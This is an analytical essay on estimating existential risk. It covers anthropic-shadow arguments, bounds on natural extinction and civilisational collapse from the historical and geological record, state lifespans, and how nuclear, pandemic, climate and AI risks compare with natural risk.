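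where the unadjusted formula had e^(−mt) alone. The extra factor makes high rates somewhat easier to reconcile with the record, but the exponential still dominates. The likely bound loosens from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 51,000, and the near-certain bound from 1 in 14,500 to about 1 in 12,000. Both changes are smaller than a factor of two, however rare the step is.

The bias stays small because humans have found a longer history than lucky survivors in a dangerous world should expect. Suppose that species die out after 1,000 years on average, and that the step takes a million years on average. Very few species would ever produce observers. Nearly all of those that did would have taken the step unusually early, after about 1,000 years, because hardly any species would last longer. Their scientists would therefore find a record of about 1,000 years. If two steps were needed, the typical record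 would be about 2,000 years.

This reasoning fails if observers cannot appear early. Suppose that the step always takes a fixed time τ, with no variation at all. Every species that produces observers then has a record of at least τ, and only the time since then is informative. The relative likelihood becomes

e^(−m(t − τ))

If τ is 195,000 years, only the last 5,000 years of a 200,000-year record count, and the likely bound weakens to about 1 in 2,200 a year. If τ is the full 200,000 years, the exponent is zero and every extinction rate predicts the record equally well, so the record provides no bound.

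The paper rejects this version as implausible, because chance plays some part in almost every biological and cultural process. Its example is an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year. At that rate, the paper gives a 1 in 200 million chance of surviving 200,000 years, though its own formula gives e^(−20), or about 1 in 485 million. Observers could then arise in a species that beat those odds, or in one that developed science unusually fast. Nearly all of them would have long records only if fast development were even less likely than surviving that long by luck. The paper considers it exceptionally overconfident to put the odds of language, writing and science developing within ten thousand years that low. The corrected figure would require even more confidence, so the error does not weaken the argument.

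Less rigid versions have the same problem. If the step becomes more likely over time, its timing can be made predictable enough for a 200,000-year record to be normal even at the near-certain bound. But observers would then have less than a one in a trillion chance of appearing within 10,000 years, and only about a 1% chance within 100,000.

Archaeology gives some support for variable timing. Symbolic art, ornaments and finely made blades became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but some communities in Africa had art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago. This gap of more than 100,000 years suggests that cultural development had no fixed timetable. The gap is weaker evidence about science, which nobody developed early, and a defender of the fixed-time model could say the slow part came later.

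The low extinction rates of other mammals are also evidence against a large bias. If humans' long survival were only a precondition for our being here to observe it, we would have no reason to expect other mammals to survive long too.

### Whether there is any bias to correct

The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that these corrections are unnecessary. People's beliefs should depend on the evidence they have, and it does not matter in itself that they could not easily have had different evidence. Life's long survival is therefore evidence that fatal disasters are rare, even though no one would have been around to observe that life had died out.

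The objection often relies on a comparison with fishing. Someone who catches only large fish in a net with six-inch holes learns nothing about whether the pond contains small ones. Thomas points out that this depends on how the fisher got the net. If a designer who knew the pond made the net to catch every fish in it, the large holes are evidence that there are no small fish. Similarly, survivors must have a clean record, but one also has to ask whether their existence is evidence of safety.

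He argues that survivors can treat their long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack lives on Earth, where an eruption could have prevented his birth. Jill studies Earth's history from Mars, where eruptions threaten no one. She could have discovered that life on Earth had ended, so for her its long survival is ordinary evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. If Jack and Jill share everything they know, the only difference left is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, which has no bearing on how common fatal eruptions are. So if Jill should conclude that Earth is fairly safe, Jack should too.

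The arithmetic behind the factor of 5.5 is correct, but it starts from the true probability and works out what survivors would find. People who study the past have to reason the other way, from what they find to the probability. Suppose that a species has lived through 22 periods and finds evidence of eruptions in two of them, or 1 in 11. It wants to know whether the true probability of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2, as the shadow argument might suggest, or 1 in 11, as in its record. As before, the species has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption.

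| Evidence | Chance if P is 1 in 2 | Chance if P is 1 in 11 | Which value it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving 22 periods | 1 in 515,000 | 15% | 1 in 11, by 79,000 to 1 |
| Two eruptions, given survival | 28% | 1.9% | 1 in 2, by 15 to 1 |
| Both together | 1 in 1.8 million | 0.28% | 1 in 11, by 5,200 to 1 |

The shadow argument uses only the middle row. Given that the species survived, finding two eruptions does suggest that eruptions are more common than the record shows, but survival itself is far stronger evidence that they are not. Together, the two effects give exactly the same result as two heads in 22 tosses of a biased coin, so the observed frequency is a fair guide. Thomas calls the mistake base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how likely something was before the latest piece of evidence.

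He makes the same complaint about the observer-timing models. They take it as given that humans became observers before dying out, and then ask what else the record shows. Becoming observers required surviving for a long time, so that fact is evidence too. With all of it included, the likelihood is

P(the step came within t years) × e^(−mt)

The first factor describes how fast observers develop and does not depend on the extinction rate, so it cancels when rates are compared. This leaves the unadjusted formula, even if the step takes a fixed time. On this view, Tegmark and Bostrom did not need their indirect method either. The absence of vacuum decay in the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang already implies, at 95% confidence, an average interval of at least 4.5 billion years, which is a tighter limit than theirs.

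A defender of the shadow has two main answers. One is that people should treat their own existence as given and never as evidence. This has odd consequences. Suppose one of two mountain routes kills 99% of climbers and the other kills 1%. A climber who has forgotten which is which picks one at random, survives, and has to cross again. No dead climber could have considered the question, but the survivor still has excellent reason to take the same route.

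The other answer appeals to a large universe. If there are enough inhabited planets, some observers will reach humanity's stage of history whatever the rate of catastrophes, so the fact that someone has reached it is no evidence of safety. Whether this argument successfully defends the anthropic shadow depends on how people should reason from their own position, which is disputed. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, describe the two best-known rules. Under the self-indication assumption, a person's existence is evidence for any hypothesis that makes it more likely, so survival is evidence of safety after all. Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they had been picked at random from a population of observers called the reference class. If that class contains only observers at the same stage of their planets' history, survival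 is not evidence of safety and the shadow remains. If it contains observers from every stage, survival is evidence of safety, because a safe universe has a larger share of observers at late stages.

So the shadow needs a narrow reference class, and that choice is hard to justify. It is also unclear what "the same stage" would mean for an alien species. Brewer and colleagues argue that substantive conclusions do not depend on the choice of class as long as it is large enough for the question, which gives no reason to prefer the narrow class. Thomas avoids the choice by holding that people in ordinary situations should match their beliefs to known chances, whatever follows for someone who has no idea who or where they are. He admits that this is contentious.

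Thomas's argument is the more convincing, but Karnofsky's premise does not depend on it. If Thomas is right, the risk of natural extinction is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year. If he is wrong and the step to observers was a random event, the risk is probably below 1 in 51,000 a year, still less than 0.2% a century. The record is useless only to someone who rejects his argument and also believes that science could hardly have developed earlier than it did.

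### Toba and the claimed bottleneck

Narrow escapes provide another test, because they leave survivors who can find the evidence. If natural disasters regularly came close to killing everyone, the geological record and human DNA should show signs of it. Researchers have proposed two cases of near-extinction.

The Toba eruption, 74,000 years ago, was the most severe of the past two million years. Ćirković and colleagues described it as perhaps the only existential catastrophe that almost happened, and cited work suggesting that it may have cut the human population to about 1,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this. Sediment from Lake Malawi shows no severe volcanic winter in East Africa, and archaeological sites in South Africa show communities thriving before and after the eruption. Most other great apes had no population collapse at the time, though eastern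 chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans may have. Climate records averaged over decades could miss a few terrible years followed by a quick recovery, so this evidence does not rule out a short disaster. But it is hard to believe that humans survived only by extraordinary luck, since an eruption that nearly wiped out such an adaptable species should have driven some others extinct.

Even a true near miss would not overturn the bound. Suppose Toba had a 50% chance of killing everyone, and eruptions of its size come as often as every 60,000 years. The extinction rate would then be 1 in 120,000 a year, which is below the likely bound for the species but above the tighter bound for the genus. At least one of the two assumptions is therefore probably too pessimistic.

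In 2023 Hu and colleagues used the genomes of living people to argue that the population of human ancestors shrank to about 1,280 breeding individuals roughly 900,000 years ago and stayed that small for more than 100,000 years. Other geneticists have since argued that the pattern may be an artefact of the statistical method.

If the bottleneck did happen, a lasting change in climate or habitat is a more plausible cause than a sudden disaster, which would not normally keep a population small for thousands of generations. The population would also have survived for 100,000 years while it was small and easier to wipe out. By the usual formula, that makes a yearly extinction risk above 1 in 43,000 unlikely even at that size. The bottleneck came long before the 200,000-year record of *Homo sapiens* begins, so it could affect only the bound for the genus. Even if those ancestors had died out, the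 genus might have continued, because *Homo erectus* was also living in Asia.

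## Survival of the species and survival of civilisation

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimate upper bounds on the risk of human extinction, but Karnofsky's premise is about civilisation. Civilisation is far younger than the species, so its shorter record of survival can rule out only very high risks.

The length of the record depends on what counts as civilisation. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, dates civilisation in any form to about 10,000 years ago. The first large states appeared about 5,000 years ago, and industrial society is about 250 years old. The table applies the earlier formula for the likely and near-certain bounds to each record. The last column uses P = 1/(3n), a formula Baum takes from risk analysis for failures that have never happened, where n is the number of years without one. All the figures are calculated from these two formulas and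 are not published estimates of the risk to civilisation.

| Record | Length in years | Likely bound, per year | Likely bound, per century | Near-certain bound, per century | Estimate from Baum's formula, per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisation in any form | 10,000 | 1 in 4,300 | 2.3% | 13% | 0.3% |
| States | 5,000 | 1 in 2,200 | 4.5% | 24% | 0.7% |
| Industrial society | 250 | 1 in 110 | 60% | over 99% | 12% |

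For comparison, the likely bound on the risk of natural extinction was about 0.1% a century. The 60% in the bottom row is also an upper bound, so it does not mean that industrial society will probably collapse. Even at that level of risk, industrial society would have had a one in ten chance of lasting 250 years, so its survival so far does not show that the risk is low.

For most of the past 10,000 years there was no global civilisation, only separate societies, and we know from the record only that at least one of them always survived. The record of the genus *Homo* has the same weakness. Even the 2.3% figure in the top row therefore applies to today's civilisation only if that civilisation is at least as hard to destroy as all those societies were together.

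The evidence about civilisational collapse is in one respect better than the evidence about extinction, because a worldwide collapse would leave survivors whose descendants could find the ruins. Archaeologists have found no sign of an earlier civilisation that fell everywhere at once, and survivorship bias has little effect on that finding.

### What geology adds

A ceiling of 2.3% or 4.5% a century is too high to support the claim that natural threats to civilisation are rare. Rocks and craters provide better evidence because they preserve traces of large events from long before cities existed. Mani et al. (2023) call the geological record humanity's greatest tool for understanding its exposure to rare, severe natural risks.

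The higher estimate for supervolcanic eruptions is 1 in 170 a century, and the long-run average for asteroids of a kilometre or more is 1 in 5,000. Even if every one of these events ended civilisation, the combined risk would be about 0.6% a century. That is a quarter of the upper limit on the risk implied by civilisation's own 10,000-year record, so the geological evidence supports Karnofsky's premise more strongly than the reason he gives for it.

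Civilisation might collapse after an event too small to kill everyone, and smaller events are more common. Baum notes that nobody has studied how large an eruption would have to be to cause a collapse. Eruptions of magnitude 7 on the volcanic explosivity index throw out at least 100 cubic kilometres of material. *Four Global Catastrophic Risks* puts the average interval between them at no more than a few hundred years, and gives the same range for pandemics and geomagnetic storms.

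Suppose a magnitude 7 eruption happens every 500 years. Civilisation would then have lived through about 20 of them, and by the likely bound fewer than one in eight could be severe enough to end it. However, only one has happened since industrialisation began, the eruption of Tambora in Indonesia in 1815. Harvests failed in Europe and North America the following year, and people went hungry. At that time, most people there still relied on nearby farms for food.

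### Whether modern society is more exposed

Baum mainly objects that the survival record describes people who lived very differently from us. He separates risk into the hazard, the people exposed to it and their vulnerability. Volcanoes and asteroids have changed little in 200,000 years, but vulnerability has changed enormously, and a calculation that assumes constant risk leaves this out.

Solar storms threaten civilisation far more than they threaten the species. In 1859 the Carrington event disrupted telegraph systems, and a storm of similar size struck in 1921. Estimates of the average interval between such storms range from 100 to 500 years. Stronger storms occurred in 660 BC, AD 775 and AD 994. A hunter-gatherer would have seen bright auroras and come to no harm. Today a storm the size of the Carrington event could drive damaging currents through long power lines, and water pumps, fuel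 supplies and refrigerated food all depend on electricity. Humans have survived thousands of such storms, but we can't infer from this how a power grid would cope.

In studies of a repeat of the Carrington event, estimates vary widely and run as high as trillions of dollars in damage and several years of recovery. Baum acknowledges that this work does not suggest that civilisation would collapse, though nobody has examined that possibility directly.

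Trade creates similar weak points. When Eyjafjallajökull erupted in Iceland in 2010, it released about a two-thousandth of the material needed to count as a super-eruption, yet authorities closed the airspace over much of northern Europe. Baum cites work that identifies seven places where a moderate eruption could do disproportionate harm, including the Strait of Malacca, a major shipping route, and Taiwan, which makes many of the world's semiconductors. A pandemic could interrupt food supplies by keeping workers at home. A few countries also produce most of the grain that others import, so poor harvests there raise prices everywhere.

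Baum's list of the risks most likely to be large includes natural pandemics, damage to infrastructure from solar storms, and accidental nuclear war. Seven times between 1990 and 2018, an object from space exploded or struck and prompted some kind of military reaction. In 1967 a solar storm interfered with an American early-warning radar in Alaska, and US forces suspected Soviet jamming. The last item on the list is a failure of stratospheric geoengineering, a proposed way to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. If a disaster stopped the spraying, temperatures would rise quickly.

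Nuclear war and failed geoengineering could follow a natural event, but most of the damage would come from human technology. Baum would accept this, since he suggests dropping the distinction between natural and human-made risks. He leaves open how large the risks are and describes his conclusions as tentative. His argument removes a reason for confidence, but it does not show that the danger is high.

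### Whether modern society is safer

People now live on every continent, in far greater numbers than in any earlier society, and Baum agrees that this may have lowered some of the risks. Astronomers can find asteroids decades before an impact. Doctors can identify a new virus within weeks and make vaccines against it. Rich countries can import food after a bad harvest, whereas a medieval village had to live on what it had stored.

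Covid-19 was a partial test of whether civilisation can survive a severe pandemic. Baum quotes a definition of a severe pandemic as one that kills 0.1% of the world's population. The estimated chance of one is 1.6% a year. Covid had passed that threshold by January 2022, with an estimated 12.7 million deaths. Governments closed borders and factories, and there were shortages, but most people could still get food and power. The virus killed only a small fraction of those it infected, so it is weak evidence of what a much deadlier disease would do.

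World cereal stocks usually amount to three to four months of normal consumption. Governments could make these last longer by rationing and by feeding people the grain now given to livestock. But the haze from a very large eruption could last for years, so people would also need to keep growing or catching food in the least affected places.

The danger a disaster poses depends largely on whether it is regional or global. Trade makes a local drought less dangerous because food can come from elsewhere. But if harvests fail on several continents at once, no region has much to spare, exporting countries may keep what they have, and countries that rely on imports are worse off than if they had never specialised. Modern society is therefore probably safer than earlier societies from ordinary disasters, but it may be more vulnerable to the very largest, which are the ones that matter here.

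### How states have ended

Researchers can study hundreds of failures on a smaller scale. Luke Kemp, who researches societal collapse at the University of Cambridge, compiled start and end dates for more than 440 states between 3100 BC and 2021 in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024). He defines a state as having central institutions that impose rules on a population and extract resources from it by coercion. The dates reflect common opinion among experts. Kemp left out 30 cases because their dates or their status as states were too uncertain, including the Maya and the Indus Valley civilisation, two of the best-known examples of collapse.

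Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, used this dataset to test whether states become more fragile with age. They applied survival analysis, a method for studying deaths and mechanical failures. For each age, they calculated what share of the states that reached it ended soon afterwards. If states do not become more fragile with age, that share is the same at every age, as the extinction calculation assumes for species. An earlier study of 42 empires had found that the share was constant.

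Scheffer and colleagues found a different pattern, in which a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports that the analysis covered 324 states from 2000 BC to AD 1800, and that a separate database of 291 societies gave similar results. The 200 years in the title is the age at which the risk stops rising, and many states lasted longer. Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025) gives an average lifespan of 326 years for all states and 155 for empires of more than a million square kilometres.

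The risk may be rising because of environmental damage, growing inequality and institutions that enrich a few people at everyone else's expense, among other things. Tim Kohler, one of the researchers, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that droughts and other catastrophes are often just triggers, and that their effect depends on a society's internal condition. The Pueblo farmers of the American Southwest went through crises in about 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and recovered more slowly each time. Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) cautions that such examples are not conclusive evidence.

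The calculation assumes a constant risk, so if global civilisation ages in the same way, its past survival makes it look safer than it is. Nobody knows whether it ages this way. Marten Scheffer told Resource that modern technology and economic cooperation may have a stabilising effect, but he also says that modern societies cannot expect to be immune to what destabilised earlier ones.

Most states ended without a "societal collapse", a term Kemp reserves for cases in which government, the economy, population and other structures of power break down together, quickly and for a long time. Kemp's dataset counts changes of dynasty in China and Rome's change from a republic to an empire as the ends of states. In a computer model of Old World states, *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* found that 30% broke down from internal pressures, while growing neighbours annexed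 the rest.

### Local failures and global continuity

The cases that do qualify vary widely. Cahokia, a city of 10,000 to 15,000 people near the Mississippi, lost half its population within fifty years. A little over a century later, its people had abandoned the city and a large area around it, and nobody rebuilt it. Rome's population fell from about a million to 30,000, but people never left the city entirely, and the eastern half of the empire lasted another thousand years. In Britain, towns and coinage disappeared within a lifetime, while an aristocrat in southern France might have noticed little change apart from who collected the taxes.

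The Tyee (2025) reports Kemp's claim that people ate better and grew taller after the Western Roman Empire fell. *The people's history of collapse*, a summary of his book, adds that the fall was bad for many others, because their regions had specialised in a few goods and relied on trade for the rest. People who grew their own food could do well without imperial rule, but few people in a modern city could do well without shops and electricity.

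The survival of civilisation as a whole through all these failures supports Karnofsky's view that it is robust, but only to the extent that the failures were independent. If ten regions each have an independent 10% chance of collapse in a given century, the chance that all ten collapse is one in 10 billion. If the collapse of any one region brings down the rest, the chance is at least 10%. The historical record comes mostly from a world closer to the first case, and trade, finance and shared technology have since moved the world towards the second.

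Around 1200 BC, a network of states in the eastern Mediterranean and Near East that relied on each other for food and tin collapsed together in less than a century. People elsewhere, such as in China, were unaffected. Kemp thinks the next collapse would probably be global, swift and irreversible, according to Penguin's summary of his book *Goliath's Curse* (2025).

That claim goes further than the historical evidence supports. Societies today are connected but far from identical, and the failure of one does not automatically destroy the others. Hundreds of millions of people still grow much of their own food, many countries could run a basic economy without imports, and copies of most important knowledge exist on every continent. Past failures show that individual states are fragile and that having many of them provides protection, but not how much of that protection remains.

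### The Black Death and the world wars

Karnofsky supports his claim of robustness by pointing to the last century or so, which included two world wars. The First World War killed roughly 15 to 20 million people, about 1% of the world's population. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 17 and 100 million, or 1 to 5%, according to estimates that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites. The Second World War killed some 60 to 80 million, around 3%. World population was nevertheless higher in 1950 than in 1939, and output per person in West Germany and Japan had returned to its pre-war level by the mid-1950s.

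The Black Death was far worse for the places it reached. Historians usually estimate that it killed between a third and a half of Europeans in about five years, starting in 1347. Europe's population took about 150 to 200 years to recover, and England's did not return to its earlier level before the seventeenth century. Yet kings still collected taxes, courts and universities stayed open, and wages rose because workers were scarce. A society can evidently lose a large share of its people and keep functioning, even if replacing them takes centuries.

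These cases support part of Karnofsky's claim, since they make it hard to believe that killing several per cent of the world's population, or even a third of one continent's, would by itself end civilisation. But the plague left fields, tools and animals intact, so each survivor had more land and food. An asteroid winter would leave survivors with too little to eat. West Germany and Japan also rebuilt with help from the United States, whose factories the war had not damaged. After a global disaster, there might be no undamaged country to help.

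In the Americas, diseases brought by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous population, according to one estimate that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites. The Aztec and Inca states fell during the same period, but they were also being conquered, so the effect of the epidemics alone can't be known. About 10 million people still speak Quechua, the language of the Incas, so even after these losses, much of a culture outlived its state.

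Kemp counts at least a dozen times in the last century when the world came frighteningly close to nuclear war. Such near misses do not affect population figures, so steady population growth is weak evidence that the century was safe.

### Whether survivors would rebuild

A global collapse would end civilisation permanently only if survivors never rebuilt it. Baum reports that Bostrom and Ord both think full recovery very likely in most cases, though they argue for this only briefly. In a more detailed analysis published in 2019, Baum and colleagues were less optimistic. No advanced global civilisation has collapsed before, and there is little research on what would follow.

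One reason for optimism about recovery is that Earth should remain habitable for roughly a billion years. If a million people survived and their numbers grew by 1% a year, they would reach a billion in about 700 years. At 0.1% a year, which is closer to the pre-industrial rate, it would take about 7,000 years. People also invented farming and cities independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that neither was a fluke. Survivors would start with domesticated crops, scrap metal and books, none of which the first farmers had.

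Survivors trying to rebuild civilisation might lack advantages that the first farmers had. Farming spread after the last ice age, and Baum cites work suggesting that the mild, stable climate of the past 10,000 years may have been crucial to it. A catastrophe that ruined the climate might remove that condition. Miners have already taken much of the coal, oil and metal ore that was easiest to reach, so a second industrial revolution could be harder than the first, although large deposits of surface coal remain. Practical skills could disappear within a generation or two if nobody used them, even if the manuals survived.

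Civilisation might also collapse and recover repeatedly without ever advancing further. Baum describes a proposal by Loper in which solar storms on the scale of the Carrington event destroy each electrical civilisation before it can protect its equipment or settle other planets. Bostrom thinks such endless cycles are unlikely and expects humanity eventually to die out or become secure. His view seems more plausible for solar storms, since people who had lost one power grid would have good reason to protect the next.

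Past collapses were local, so they are weak evidence that civilisation could withstand a global collapse or recover from one. When western Europe lost much of its learning after Rome fell, scholars in Constantinople and the Islamic world preserved many of the texts. Survivors of a global collapse would have no intact neighbour to borrow from. However, even if recovery took several thousand years, the delay would not be an existential catastrophe, though it would be a terrible loss for everyone who lived through it.

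The long-term risk from natural disasters can depend heavily on how likely civilisation is to recover. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all supervolcanic eruptions would cause a global collapse. Given the 1 in 170 chance of such an eruption per century, the risk of collapse would be 1 in 340 per century. If survivors rebuilt nine times out of ten, the risk of losing civilisation permanently would be 1 in 3,400 per century.

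## Human-made threats and how experts rank them

Nuclear weapons have existed only since 1945, so the 200,000 years that humans survived before then are no evidence about nuclear war. For the 81 years since, the earlier formula for the likely bound gives ln(10)/81 = 0.028, or about 1 in 35 a year. A risk of that size would almost certainly destroy humanity within a century, so the bound excludes very little. Genetic engineering began in 1973, which gives a bound of about 1 in 23 a year. Nobody has yet lived alongside a large population of human-level AI systems, so there is no comparable record for AI.

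Even the years since 1945 are poor evidence about the danger of nuclear war, because no two nuclear powers have fought one. The period helps show how often such wars start, but not how many people would survive one. To judge human-made threats, researchers have to work out how each could end civilisation and where that sequence of events might stop.

### Nuclear war

The worst effects of a nuclear war might come from smoke. Burning cities would send soot into the stratosphere, where it would spread and block sunlight, as dust does after an asteroid impact. Researchers call this a nuclear winter. Harvests would fail even in countries that no missile had hit, and the war would also destroy many of the ports, factories and governments needed for relief.

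Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the Cuban Missile Crisis to compare this danger with the natural risk. President John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war in 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Take the lower figure, and suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause human extinction through nuclear winter. The risk for that year was then

1/3 × 1/1,000 = 1/3,000

This is more than four times the near-certain upper bound on the annual risk of natural extinction, which is 1 in 14,000. It is 29 times the likely bound for the species and 290 times the bound for the genus *Homo*.

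The example describes one exceptionally dangerous year. If all the nuclear risk since 1945 had fallen in 1962, the average risk of extinction would be about 1 in 240,000 a year, which is below the likely bound for the species. If we again assume that one nuclear war in a thousand causes extinction, an ordinary year would exceed that bound only if the chance of nuclear war were above 1.1%. Kennedy's odds were his personal impression, and the one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption.

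That assumed figure may be too high. In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord says that there is no known scientific pathway from an all-out nuclear war with current arsenals to human extinction, nor a solid account of how such a war could permanently end civilisation. Most of the likely targets are in the northern hemisphere. The soot would fall out of the stratosphere within years, and people in places such as New Zealand would have a fair chance of feeding themselves until then. Researchers also disagree about how much soot would reach the stratosphere.

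The number of nuclear warheads has fallen a long way since 1986, but Ord thinks a new arms race is likely. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in February 2026 and could not be renewed again. The MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, has left the field. Ord considers the risk higher than when he wrote *The Precipice*, mainly because Russia's invasion of Ukraine brought nuclear powers closer to war.

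### Engineered pandemics

In nature, a disease that kills quickly often has less time to spread. Someone who deliberately alters a pathogen could try to avoid this trade-off by combining high lethality, easy transmission and a long period without symptoms. The disease might then reach every continent before doctors noticed it.

Such a pathogen could also escape by accident. Ord worries about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen deadlier or more transmissible to study it, and says pathogens have escaped from laboratories more often than people realise. The number of people able to do this work is growing as techniques become easier to copy. Few of them would want to cause a catastrophe, but a larger group is more likely to include someone who would. Ord expects AI language models to speed up this spread of expertise unless developers remove the relevant abilities.

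To cause extinction, though, a disease would have to kill nearly everyone. The Zaire species of ebolavirus kills about 90% of the people it infects. An equally lethal disease that infected everyone on Earth would leave more than 800 million survivors. To leave fewer than 5,000, it would have to kill all but about one person in 1.6 million, including people on remote islands and those with unusual immunity.

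Changing one trait of a pathogen can also affect its other traits. H5N1 influenza has killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it. In 2012 Ron Fouchier and colleagues altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. None of the six ferrets infected this way died, and the altered virus seemed to spread less efficiently than the 2009 pandemic strain. A determined group might overcome such problems or release several diseases at once, but it could not easily test the result on people without being noticed.

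Defences against pandemics have improved since *The Precipice* was published. Experts expected a Covid-19 vaccine to take at least a couple of years, but several were ready within one. Laboratories can now sequence all the genetic material in a sample, which could reveal a new pathogen before anyone knows to look for it. Better ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light could slow the spread of any airborne disease, including new ones. But Ord also notes that people united against Covid-19 for only a few months before dividing along political lines, and that Britain and the United States spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic.

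These reasons for doubt apply mainly to extinction. A disease that killed half of humanity would leave four billion people alive, but it would test global civilisation much more severely than Covid-19 did.

### Extreme climate change

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite the economist Martin Weitzman, who in 2009 suggested a rough 1% chance that human activity will warm the planet by 20°C. Heat stress would then make most of the world uninhabitable, because in extreme heat and humidity sweat no longer cools the body, and people can die even if they rest in the shade.

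How much the planet warms depends on how much carbon dioxide people emit and on climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming from doubling its concentration. If S is the sensitivity, C the concentration and C₀ the pre-industrial concentration, then roughly

warming = S × log₂(C/C₀)

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, long gave a likely range for S of 1.5 to 4.5°C. It has since narrowed this to 2.5 to 4°C and considers it 95% likely that S is below 5°C. If S is 5°C, warming of 20°C would take four doublings, or 16 times the pre-industrial concentration. If S is 4°C, it would take five doublings, or 32 times the pre-industrial concentration. The present concentration is about 1.5 times the pre-industrial one.

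Emissions are also lower than in the worst scenarios. Ord says it is now clear that the world is not on RCP 8.5, the pathway used in many of the most alarming forecasts. He has lowered his estimate of the existential risk from climate change for both reasons. The formula makes warming of 20°C look far less plausible than it did in 2009, but it assumes that sensitivity stays the same as the planet warms, which may not be true in a much hotter world. A more moderate rise could still cause famine and mass migration, and might make war between nuclear powers more likely.

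### Dangers that build up and dangers met once

Asteroids and nuclear war are examples of what Bostrom calls state risks, which people face for as long as they remain in a dangerous condition. An asteroid could hit Earth in any century, and a nuclear war could start in any year that countries have nuclear weapons. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) explains that a step risk comes instead from a single transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligent AI. The danger rises sharply during or soon after the transition, then stops accumulating.

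The total chance of catastrophe from a state risk therefore grows the longer people wait. A step risk does not grow in this way, and waiting may even reduce it if people use the time to prepare.

AI usually counts as a step risk because people expect little risk to remain after the transition, whether it goes well or badly. McAleese reasons that a superintelligent AI with harmful aims would soon cause a catastrophe, whereas one with good aims could protect people from most other dangers.

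He uses the distinction to ask whether delay would be safer. As a very uncertain guess, he supposes that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers this by one percentage point. Ord estimates the total natural risk at 1 in 10,000 a century, so a year's delay would add about 0.0001 percentage points of natural risk. If natural disasters were the only other danger, delay would remove 10,000 times as much risk as it added. Human-made threats make waiting riskier, but on Ord's estimates they add less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. The conclusion still depends on the guess that a year of research lowers the risk by that much.

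Karnofsky's human-level AI fits the idea of a step less well than superintelligence does. Systems with ordinary human abilities might not be able to remove the other risks, and companies would keep training new versions and running more copies. Each new version could have new aims. The danger might therefore begin with a transition but continue for decades, like the danger from nuclear arsenals.

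### The asteroid test

Some people have proposed using natural risk as a standard for how much human-made risk is acceptable. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent discusses one such proposal, the "asteroid test". It came up in debates about whether particle accelerators at Brookhaven and at CERN, the European physics laboratory, could destroy the Earth. An asteroid ten kilometres across hits about once in 100 million years. Allowing for some chance that people would survive, this gives an extinction risk of between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion a year. Under the test, an artificial risk is acceptable if it is below about 1 in a billion a year. A stricter version requires it to be far below that.

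If Ord's estimates are right, the main human-made threats would all exceed a limit of 1 in a billion a year. He put the existential risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 a century, or about 1 in 100,000 a year, which is 10,000 times the limit. He put the risk from AI at 1 in 10 a century. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 1 in 1,000 a year, or a million times the limit.

Kent thinks the test is a poor guide to what is acceptable, because an unavoidable danger does not justify imposing an avoidable one. Everyone now alive will probably die of natural causes within 120 years, but nobody would use those deaths to excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people a year. The test also assumes that people must accept the asteroid risk, although they can look for asteroids and may be able to deflect them.

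Another method is to multiply the probability of a catastrophe by the number of people it would kill. One study of the Brookhaven accelerator put the risk of disaster at no more than 1 in 50 million over ten years, which some physicists found reassuring. With a world population of six billion, that bound allows up to 120 expected deaths, and Kent doubts that anyone would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people. British rules on radioactive waste tried to keep the yearly chance of an accident that might kill a handful of people below one in a million. Kent calculates that treating the whole population equally carefully would require a risk far below 10⁻¹⁵ a year, a limit a million times stricter than the asteroid test. If future generations count as well, the risk would have to be far below 10⁻²².

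Some would reply that such standards would stop useful research, or that an experiment's benefits should count too. Kent accepts part of this, and says many thoughtful people find the asteroid test reasonable. But as astronomers find more asteroids and show that they will miss Earth, the natural risk falls, so an experiment that passed the test last year might fail it this year without having become more dangerous.

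Karnofsky does not rely on the test because he is comparing which threats could end civilisation, not which risks people should accept. Estimates of natural risk still help in deciding where effort should go, as long as nobody mistakes an upper bound for an estimate. For example, Ord's figure for nuclear war is slightly below the likely upper bound on natural extinction risk, 1 in 870 a century, but ten times higher than his own estimate of all natural risk.

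### Estimates compared

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held an Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They made forecasts, explained their reasons and tried to change each other's minds, with cash prizes for doing so. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few people changed their minds.

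Tournament participants estimated the chances of catastrophe, in which more than 10% of people die within five years, and of extinction, in which fewer than 5,000 remain. Ord's figures are for existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction, and cover the next hundred years, whereas the tournament's run to 2100. The tournament's figures are medians, and its expert figures for individual threats come from specialists in those threats.

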